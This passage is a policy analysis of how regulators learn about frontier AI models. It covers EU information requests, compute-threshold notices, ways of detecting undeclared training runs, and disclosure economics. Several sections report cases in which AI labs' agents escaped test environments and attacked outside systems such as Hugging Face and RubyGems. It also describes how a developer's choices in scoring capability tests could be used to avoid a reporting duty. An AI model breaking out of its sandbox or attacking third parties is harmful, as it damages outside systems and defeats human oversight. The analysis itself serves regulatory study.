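The AI Office can request information without waiting for incident reports. On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. The document was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, considered misleading given how much the Office asked for. The Office also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55.

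OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the break-ins. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests were part of the August batch or came later.

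The Commission does not appear to have explained publicly what the documents lacked, but its other statements give some idea. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in October that the first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation of models and the monitoring of how people use them. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. A company might describe what its agents did in one break-in without answering that more general question. Regnier had also said that incident reports must be "quite precise and accurate about the measures you are aiming to take", which suggests that the Commission wanted more detail about remedies.

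Since August the Commission has been able to fine a developer for supplying incomplete information in response to a formal request, so omitting an awkward test result is riskier there than in a voluntary briefing. A formal request also lets the AI Office choose the questions, instead of leaving the company to choose which documents to send.

The AI Office still has to know what to ask when it requests information. It could question OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident because that case was public. The August requests went out 11 days before the German website incident became known and 18 days before the RubyGems incident did. A broad question about escapes from test environments might have revealed both, if the Commission asked one and OpenAI answered fully. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether that happened.

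### Waiting for access to Mythos

European officials knew about Anthropic's Mythos models from the company's announcements but could not examine them. The models are unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic announced the first, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations.

By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to its models. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's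 *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

ENISA had access to a later model, Mythos 5, by 10 September. That was three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), and five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

Access came within six weeks of the new powers, which fits Regnier's prediction. But the Commission is not known to have issued a formal demand, and access went to ENISA, an agency that does not enforce the AI Act. Anthropic may have acted because the Commission could now make a formal demand, or because negotiations that began in the spring had finished.

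No notification rule would have shortened the wait. An Article 52 notice would have given the Commission a compute figure but no chance to test the model. The Commission could test it only if Anthropic agreed or if the Commission used its own power to require access, which it could not do until August.

### Duty, choice and outsiders

The clearest result of a legal reporting channel in these cases was OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, although lawyers dispute whether the law required it. There may have been a second report on the German website. From 24 August, formal requests obliged companies to answer questions, and their answers may prove to be the most useful information of the year. The public has not seen the reports or the answers and knows of them only through officials and journalists. California's incident rule is not known to have produced anything on these cases.

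The companies chose to disclose several important facts. OpenAI identified its models as the source of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own break-ins within days. OpenAI later published the additional misalignment cases. Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence that a company will sometimes volunteer bad news, because no outsider is known to have found its cases first. But it came just after OpenAI's, when another admission would attract less attention than the first.

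Outsiders discovered the rest. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and disclosed it before OpenAI came forward. Independent researchers exposed the incidents involving the German website and RubyGems months later, without help from any notification rule. The agents had left traces on systems outside OpenAI, where other people could find them. Benton also mentions an incident in which agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, which researchers searching public websites would have had little chance of finding.

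## How would a regulator know that a notice is missing or false?

A public launch can expose a missing notice, but a regulator has no dependable way to find an unreported model that stays inside the company. Training takes place on machines that the developer owns or rents, where outsiders cannot look. A false figure for training compute is hard to detect whether or not the model is released, because outsiders can only roughly estimate the true amount.

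### What a compute figure leaves out

Unlike a launch announcement, a compute notice doesn't describe what a model can do, only how much computation was used to train it. An official who reads "3.6 × 10^25 FLOP" learns that the training run was large, but has to infer from that whether the model is unusually good at finding security flaws, and this inference is becoming less reliable.

Better algorithms are one reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A developer could therefore match today's 10^26-FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP in about two years at the slow end of that range, or in less than seven months at the fast end.

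Developers can also use more compute after training, for example by letting a model reason at length or produce many answers and keep the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this can greatly change a model's risks. A model might fail a task with one second of computing time and succeed with an hour, but the training compute reported in the notice would be the same. Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability.

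*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that includes the compute a model uses when it runs, known as inference compute. It adds the logarithms of the two amounts, each with a weight:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Someone would have to choose the weights a and b. The larger difficulty for a notification rule is that inference compute depends on how people use the model, which the developer does not know before launch. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that better algorithms would make a threshold for inference compute less effective over time, just as they do for training compute.

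*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler's view of the threshold as a first filter does not fully answer her criticism, because nobody looks more closely at a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

### How many models pass the thresholds

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It thinks another 22 fall below that level but cannot rule them out. The newest models in the count date from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26, the only two estimates above 10^26. It calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 ×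 10^25.

No public count appears to exist of the notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as of late 2026. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed the threshold review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months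 later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. No decision was known by early December.

The Commission has reason to raise the threshold as training runs grow and to lower it as algorithms improve. Raising it to 10^26 would match California's threshold and greatly reduce the number of notices. A threshold that high would have excluded nearly all the models on Epoch AI's list, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25.

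### Triggers based on capability or company size

A trigger based on measured capability would address the main criticism of compute thresholds, because it would cover distilled or unusually efficient models. But the notice would arrive only after most training was over.

The result would also depend on how the developer ran the tests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes one such decision in OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the task as completed, assuming that the model was able to help but unwilling. Suppose a law required notice of any model that could complete half of 100 hacking tasks, and a model completed 40, failed 40 and refused 20. It would score 60 by OpenAI's method and 40 if refusals counted as failures. A developer that wanted to avoid giving notice would prefer to count refusals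 as failures, and could defend that as a technical choice.

A company's size or research spending would be easier to check. SB 53 already uses revenue to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties, but only after they have crossed the compute threshold. A law could instead require every company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research to report all its large models. The regulator would know from company accounts which companies had to report, and could question any that had reported nothing, whether or not they had launched a model.

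However, spending is a poor measure of danger. Such a law would miss a small company that had trained a dangerous model cheaply, and would cover a large one whose research was harmless. Companies would also argue about which spending counted as AI research. It might work best to use spending to determine which companies must report, and compute or capability to determine which models they must report. The law could then require each company to confirm at regular intervals that it had nothing new to declare, as BIS proposed in 2024 for companies that had already reported once. The regulator could then notice a missing report even if the company hadn't launched a model.

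### Estimating compute from public information

Outsiders can apply the same formulas as developers if they know a model's size and the amount of training text, or the number of chips and the length of the training run. Some companies publish these details, and Inflection AI gave the compute for its Inflection-2 model in the launch post. But Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, and that the most capable systems are the least transparent.

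A developer's passing remark can help a little. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate suggests that a notice was due under the EU threshold, but the range is too wide to verify the compute figure in such a notice.

When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off a figure for the model in question. To check the method, it estimated each known model's compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. Only the estimate exceeds the EU's threshold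 of 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly accused Alibaba of failing to notify.

An estimate of 6 × 10^25 is much better evidence, because the model would still be above the EU threshold if the estimate were five times too high. But Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which now include many leading models. Their scores depend partly on the compute they use when answering. Image and video models often have no comparable scores.

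Outside estimates can therefore give a regulator grounds to ask about a missing notice when a model is far above the threshold, but they are not enough to show that a developer who reported 2 × 10^25 FLOP should have reported 3 × 10^25. In the EU that error would usually matter little, because the same duties apply at both figures, unless the developer was arguing that its model barely exceeded the threshold. An underestimate that keeps a model below 10^25 matters more, but in that case the regulator has no notice to check.

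### Chips, cloud records and electricity

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies make nearly all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further research could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A regulator can use sales records to identify which companies are able to train a model above the threshold, but the records do not show whether a company used its chips to do one large training run, to do many small ones or to answer customers' questions.

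Cloud companies know more, because they rent out computing by the hour and can see how many chips a customer uses at once. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites proposals for cloud companies to keep records for regulators and verify what customers report, but notes that these records are useful only if the company can tell training from other work. In the paper's experiments, a program made this distinction with 98.2% accuracy using the chips' built-in measurements, such as power and temperature, without access to the customer's model or data. But a customer may split its work between several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of it, and a developer with its own data centres has no outside supplier to keep such records.

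Electricity and cooling equipment can reveal the data centre itself. Satellite images reliably show sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling plants are unusually large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that found every such site in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s uses cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. At half their peak speed, those 1,000 chips would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 234 days, so a training run above the threshold could take place in a building that satellite images would not identify as a data centre.

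The leading developers' largest data centres are not secret, so a regulator's problem there is finding out what the machines are doing. Suppose an electricity meter shows that a site with 10,000 H100s ran at full power for 84 days. The same reading could come from training a single model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, if the chips averaged 50% of their peak speed, or with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, if they averaged 35%. It could also come from serving customers, in which case there was no training run to report.

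### Requests, tests and whistleblowers

The AI Office can also ask companies directly, as it did in August 2026. To check a notice, it could request the numbers behind the compute total, such as chip-hours and average speed, and the logs they came from. A company that wanted to lie would then have to falsify many records instead of one figure. But a general question about "models" still leaves the company to decide whether an unfinished research project counts as one. Martino Lena similarly argues that the AI Office can demand safety documents, but the companies' own definitions largely determine what they contain.

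Official testing is better suited to checking claims about capability than claims about training compute. A draft EU regulation sets out how the Commission can obtain access to a model's source code, weights and infrastructure, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. An evaluator with the weights could count a model's parameters but not the tokens it was trained on. A model with 400 billion parameters would be below the EU compute threshold if trained on 3 trillion tokens and above it if trained on 15 trillion, but its size would be the same.

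Few people are available to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36. Outside experts could help, but in October 2026 the AI Office was still working out how to judge their skills and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

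Testers also need to know that a model exists before they can test it. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such teams might come across an unreported model, but visiting evaluators with access to only one named model would not.

A regulator could learn of a missing or false notice from employees. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. Finance staff, data-centre technicians and suppliers may also notice an undeclared project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, and estimate that tips contributed to about $2 billion or more in fines imposed by the US securities regulator in 2023. They are less sure how well these programmes would work against an organisation that chose loyal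 staff and told each of them very little.

Confidential notices create a further problem for whistleblowers, because an engineer may know all about a training run but not whether the company's lawyers reported it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check, under supervision, the declarations that concern their own work, so that they can point out anything false or missing. The AI Office could do something similar by interviewing a few engineers about a notice.

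### Measuring training directly

Researchers have begun to test whether a regulator could detect training from the electricity that chips use, without relying on the company's records. Training repeats a cycle of calculating and updating the model, which leaves a pattern in the current. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a probe clamped around one chip's power cables and a classifier trained to recognise the pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses recordings of the work a company has declared and looks for anything that does not match them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the pattern in the power supply of a whole data centre.

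| Study | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip, 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | One H200 chip, 23.4 hours of recordings | Flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of undeclared training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data | Detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, at a 1% false-alarm rate |

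These results are promising, but they come from single chips and a simulation. If 10,000 chips each had a probe that gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, a regulator would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. It could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, but nobody has shown how well that would work in a real data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp say their probe needs physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. A meter for the whole building would be cheaper and less intrusive, but other computing work with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

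All three methods can show that training is taking place, but a notification rule depends on the total amount. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check the total, called compute accounting:

1. The company declares how it used its chips over a period.
2. The verifier repeats samples of the declared work on trusted machines to check that the company really did it.
3. Power meters or other sensors provide an estimate of all the computing the chips did.
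4. The verifier subtracts the declared work from that total. If little is left over, there was no room for an undeclared run.

A hidden training run is harder to detect from a data centre's total computation when the data centre is larger. Running at half their peak speed for 90 days, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations. A 3% error in that total is more than 10^25 operations, enough to hide a whole training run at the EU threshold. At a site with 10,000 chips, a 3% error would be about 10^24.

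Honest companies could also fail the test. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. That gap is wider than the 30% margin the Commission allows, and a verifier that did not know the reason might mistake the extra computation for an undeclared run.

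The same work rated compute accounting as moderately feasible and less than a year from being ready. Baker and colleagues were more cautious a month later, writing that many of the technologies they reviewed had yet to be built or stress-tested. They say a few ordinary meters could measure a whole data centre, but precise readings for each chip might require changes to the servers and thousands of sensors. The 2026 experiments have improved the evidence on recognising training but have done little to solve the problem of measuring total compute.

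### Models that nobody announces

For now, outsiders find large models mainly through publicity. Epoch AI searched for them in the leading companies' recent releases, on benchmark leaderboards and among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. It acknowledges that its data cannot include models that nobody has revealed, but thinks the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known. That assumption has been reasonable while publicity has brought in customers and investors, but it would be much weaker if announcing a model led to a fine or a ban.

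The Commission can designate a model without a notification, but it first has to learn that the model exists. If it learns about models mainly from their launches, it would probably miss one that the developer neither notified nor announced. The developer's use of chips, electricity and staff would still leave traces, but these usually point to a company or a building, and an official would need some reason to ask what was happening inside.

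This also makes compliance look better than it may be. A regulator could estimate the total number of models from the overlap between two lists, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The method works only if a model's absence from one list does not make its absence from the other more likely. A developer that wanted to keep a model secret would keep it off both, so the estimate can be too low. Suppose the Commission had 30 notices, a public list had 33 models above the threshold, and 27 models appeared on both. The estimate would be 30 × 33 ÷ 27, or about 37 models. The two lists together contain 36, so the Commission might conclude that only one model was missing from both, even if developers had hidden more.

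## Does a duty to disclose change what companies announce?

A duty to disclose changes what companies announce, though not always in the way lawmakers want. Companies tend to publish good news without a law. A duty can lead them to publish bad news too if a missing report is easy to notice, but some respond by publishing less of whatever remains voluntary. Most of the evidence comes from company accounts, tax and medicine, because the AI rules are still new.

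### Why companies disclose without a law

Suppose five developers each have a model, and the models are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to a customer. Each developer knows the value of its own model and can prove it with test results at no cost. Customers know the five values but not which model has which. If nobody publishes anything, a customer will pay the average, 60, for any of them. That situation cannot last:

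1. The developers with models worth 80 and 100 publish their results, because they can then charge more than 60.
2. Customers now know that a silent developer's model is worth 20, 40 or 60, so they will pay only 40 for it. The developer with the model worth 60 publishes.
3. The two remaining models are worth 30 on average, so the developer with the model worth 40 publishes.
4. Only one developer is still silent, and customers can work out that its model is worth 20.

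Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can report or conceal each fact about a product but cannot lie, and the buyer can tell when something is missing. The buyer treats silence with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

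AI launches partly fit this picture. Developers advertise record scores, and an informed customer who finds no coding results in a launch post may suspect that the model codes badly. But a launch post has limited space. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer that has run 50 tests but has room for only eight would show its eight best. A sceptical customer would assume that the other 42 results were no better than the weakest of the eight, but would not learn how bad they were.

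### Two reasons to stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly. Suppose that publishing test results costs each developer 25, perhaps because competitors learn from them. The developer with the model worth 100 still publishes, since it keeps 75, which is more than the average price of 60. The other four models are worth 50 on average, so the developer with the model worth 80 also publishes and keeps 55. The last three are worth 40 on average. The developer with the model worth 60 would keep only 35 if it published, so it and the two below it stay silent.

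If publishing cost 15 instead, only the developers with the two worst models would stay silent. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's result that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a company will publish it. Verrecchia later found that companies are more willing to publish precise information, because withholding it does them more harm.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers also withhold news when publishing it would not affect their company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any news. Suppose there are ten developers, two with a model of each value, and only one of each pair has tested its model. Publishing is free again. If the developers whose tests showed values of 20 and 40 stay silent, outsiders can't tell them from the five that have no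 results. Outsiders would value each silent developer's model at about 51, the average for all seven, so the two with poor results have no reason to publish them.

A regulator looking for unreported training runs has the same difficulty, because most companies that report nothing have nothing to report. The regulator also normally needs evidence before it can fine a company, whereas a customer who distrusts a silent developer can buy from another one. The regular "nothing to report" emails in the 2024 US proposal would have helped with both problems, because a company that had already reported once would have had to lie to hide a later run.

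### When a duty displaces voluntary disclosure

A duty to disclose gives outsiders some information, so they have less reason to assume the worst when a company says nothing more. For this reason, economists often expect mandatory disclosure to displace voluntary disclosure. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, call the evidence mixed. In their model, where investors also have private information, a duty can increase voluntary disclosure if publishing is expensive or if investors doubt that the company has anything to disclose. They mention research results as an example, which suggests that displacement is not inevitable in AI.

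*Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) models a rule that requires only companies with bad news to publish it, and finds that stronger enforcement leads fewer companies to disclose overall. Companies with very bad news comply, because the authority would probably catch them if they didn't. Some with moderately bad news break the rule and stay silent, and those with very good news publish voluntarily to stand out. Stronger enforcement makes more companies obey, which removes some of the worst companies from the silent group. Companies with good news then gain less by standing out, so fewer of them publish. This drop in voluntary disclosure is larger than the rise in compliance, although investors misprice companies less.

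In this model, a company caught hiding bad news loses what it gained from hiding it and pays a penalty on top. It discloses if the chance of detection is above 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the penalty divided by the gain. That threshold is one half when the penalty equals the gain, and one quarter when the penalty is three times the gain. Franke and Simons find that raising the chance of detection improves compliance more efficiently than raising the penalty.

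Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021), in *When you talk, I remain silent*, found that requiring some private companies in Germany to publish more led others to publish less voluntarily. German law requires medium-sized limited-liability companies to publish much more than small ones. The researchers measured the length of each company's filings relative to the number of clicks they received, then used much larger companies to predict what the others would have published voluntarily. Near the size threshold, companies with the heavier duty published about 65% more than predicted, while those with the lighter duty published 35% less. The researchers think banks and credit bureaus learn about small companies from similar, larger ones, and so ask the small companies for less.

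The same thing could happen in California, where developers below the SB 53 thresholds might publish less because their larger competitors now publish more. It is less likely with the EU's notices, because customers and investors never see them.

Confidential reports can affect what a company says in public. Since 2016, many countries have required large multinationals to give tax authorities a confidential breakdown of their profits, taxes and activities by country. Grant and Rego (2024) counted the sentences about foreign operations in American companies' financial statements. Companies covered by the rule cut these sentences by 7% to 11.6%, compared with companies outside it. Among companies at higher risk of a tax audit, sentences about countries other than tax havens fell by 16.3% to 32.1%. Grant and Rego argue that companies did this so that auditors would find fewer contradictions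 between their public statements and their confidential reports.

An AI developer might have a similar motive to stop talking publicly about its chips or the length of its training runs. Once it has given the Commission a compute figure, each such remark gives officials another way to check that figure.

But another study of the same tax rule, *When Mandatory Private Disclosure Meets Voluntary Public Disclosure* (2024), found that multinationals became more likely to publish forecasts of their after-tax earnings. The effect was stronger in companies whose own tax information had improved. The two findings are compatible if companies withheld details that could help an auditor but published forecasts that better records had made easier to produce. A developer that has to track its compute for the regulator might likewise publish more about its costs and less about its hardware.

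### An illustration: reporting a prohibited capability

None of the three AI laws prohibits a general-purpose model merely for having a certain capability, so the following example is hypothetical and its numbers are invented. Suppose a law bans models that can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, and a developer finds that it has trained one. Four quantities affect its decision:

- B is the value of the publicity if it announces the model.
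- P is the cost of the breach if the authority learns of it, including any fine and the loss of the model.
- q is the probability that the authority discovers the breach if the developer stays silent.
- N is the additional fine for failing to notify.

If the developer discloses the model, it gains B and loses P. If it stays silent, it expects to lose q(P + N). Disclosure therefore pays when

B − P ≥ −q(P + N)

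which means that the fine for silence must be at least

N = (P − B)/q − P

Take P = 100 and B = 30. Disclosure costs the developer 70. With a one-in-five chance of discovery and no fine for silence, staying silent costs it only 20 on average. This table gives the fine that would make disclosure at least as attractive:

| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement (B = 30) | 250 | 40 | None needed |
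| Confidential notice (B = 0) | 400 | 100 | 11 |

Raising the probability of detection, q, from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the necessary fine by more than four-fifths for a public announcement and by three-quarters for a confidential notice.

A heavier penalty for the breach has the opposite effect. If the legislature doubled P to 200, the fine for silence at q = 0.2 would have to rise from 250 to 650 to keep a public announcement worthwhile. A government that raises the penalty without improving detection or raising the fine for silence gives developers more reason to hide. The fine for silence also discourages the breach. Without it, a developer that trains the banned model and hides it can expect to lose only 20. A fine of 250 raises that expected loss to 70, the same as if the developer disclosed the model.

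The table may make the confidential notice look worse than it would be in practice. Suppose 60 of the 100 in P is the official penalty and 40 is business lost to bad publicity. If the authority kept the whole case secret, a developer that notified would lose only the 60, and the necessary fine would fall to 200 at q = 0.2 and to 20 at q = 0.5. A confidential notice would then cost the developer less than a public announcement. But an authority could hardly keep the case secret if it ordered the company to withdraw a popular model.

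### Would today's fines be high enough?

The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million for failing to notify. With a confidential notice and q = 0.2, the fine for silence has to be four times the cost of admitting the breach, so €300 million would be enough only if an admission cost the company no more than €75 million. If the ban itself carried a fine of €300 million, the fine for silence would have to be €1.2 billion, or 12% of turnover. If q were 0.5 instead, the existing maximum of €300 million would be just enough.

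California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would give developers far less reason to disclose. Suppose a ban forced a developer to scrap a model that had cost $70 million in computing, which is Heim and Koessler's estimate for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the state had a 20% chance of finding an undisclosed model (q = 0.2), the fine for silence would have to be $280 million. A $1 million fine would be enough only if that chance were about 99%.

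Under today's rules, a much smaller fine is enough to encourage disclosure, because crossing a compute threshold is lawful and P is therefore zero. In the model, a company then does better by disclosing even without a fine, as long as publicity does not harm it. In practice, notifying the Commission brings costly duties. A company that the Commission discovers later must meet them too, so their cost takes the place of P. If the duties cost €10 million, a fine of €40 million would be enough at q = 0.2, well within the maximum for the company with a €10 billion turnover. A company with a turnover below €500 million faces a fine of at most €15 million, which at the same q would be enough only if the duties cost no more than €3.75 million.

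The EU's maximum fine therefore looks adequate for large developers that launch their models, since a launch makes discovery likely. It looks weaker for models kept in-house. If the chance of discovery fell to 3%, even a €300 million fine would have an expected cost of only €9 million, less than the €10 million cost of complying.

Incident reports are closer to the banned-model example, because the news is bad and can lead to lawsuits. OpenAI's notice to the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in fits the formal model, since the victim had already published its account and the chance of discovery, q, was close to one. OpenAI had less reason to expect anyone to discover its agents on the German-language website, and outsiders revealed that case first.

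### What AI developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

The fall is probably smaller than it looks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which each scored only 14. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six companies, including Mistral. Still, some companies did stop disclosing information they had given before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but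 not in 2025.

Training compute, training data and how people use the models are among the subjects companies disclose least about. The EU notice must therefore include a compute figure that developers seldom volunteer, although only the Commission receives it. Companies publish much more about the tests they run, but usually too little for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap could inflate a model's scores.

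The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. This fits the theory of unravelling, because a corporate buyer can ask detailed questions and choose another supplier if it gets no answer. The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

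Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they published more about topics such as their usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code made companies more open, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign it.

Developers also differ in when they publish safety documents. There appears to be no public count of models launched with late or missing ones. Documents published on time can still be incomplete, like the three OpenAI system cards that lacked the promised risk tiers.

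### Clinical trials and cyberattacks

Drug companies have had a duty to report bad news for much longer. A 2007 US law and a later rule require the sponsor of a covered clinical trial to register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The sponsor must also post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

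*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials from before and after the 2007 law applied. All of the trials supported psychiatric and neurological drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor registered the trial | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Sponsor posted results on the official registry | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
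| Trial was not positive, and the results stayed unpublished or appeared with a misleading interpretation | 17 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

Researchers published every positive trial without a misleading interpretation both before and after the law. All of the improvement was in the reporting of trials with unfavorable results, as the theory would predict.

The law may not explain all of the improvement. Only six of the later trials had results that were not positive, and the medical profession's main ethical code, the Declaration of Helsinki, added its own principles on registering trials and reporting results in 2008 and 2013. The FDA also examines the trials behind a new drug before approving it, so a sponsor had little chance of hiding one from the agency. That may be why sponsors posted results for all 41 later trials even though the FDA could not yet fine them. According to *Assessing compliance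 to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the agency gained that power only with a 2016 rule.

Disclosure was worse where officials paid less attention. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of 400 randomly selected trials, 30% of which had no disclosed results four years after finishing. Many trials fall outside the law's scope, so this figure does not measure violations.

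Registration makes missing results easy to find, because anyone can calculate when results are due for a trial on the public registry. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute does this in *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The FDA does pursue some sponsors. In October 2026, it sent noncompliance letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

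An EU notice could serve the same purpose as registration, because the Commission then knows to expect a model and its safety documents. But only the Commission can tell if those documents never arrive. California receives no notice when training starts, so it has no list to check the reports on internal use against.

The US rules on cyberattacks leave more to the company's judgement. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack after deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. Two companies could suffer identical attacks on the same day and disclose them weeks apart because one took longer to decide. The EU's duty to report serious incidents depends on a similar judgement.

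Companies disclose serious cyberattacks on Form 8-K, which they also use for other important events. Noh, So and Weber (2019), in *Voluntary and mandatory disclosures*, found that companies that filed more of these forms gave investors less voluntary guidance. The link grew stronger after the SEC widened the list of reportable events in 2004, which suggests managers treat mandatory and voluntary disclosure as substitutes. The study predates the cyberattack rule, so it cannot show whether companies now say less about smaller attacks.

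### What a duty adds and what it may suppress

A duty to disclose adds most when it covers information that companies have little reason to volunteer. In Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue's *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, the most efficient rule compels companies to disclose bad news and leaves them to announce good news themselves. An AI regulator following this rule would require developers to report failed safety tests, security breaches and the existence of powerful models that are not for sale. It would not ask for record benchmark scores, which developers publish anyway.

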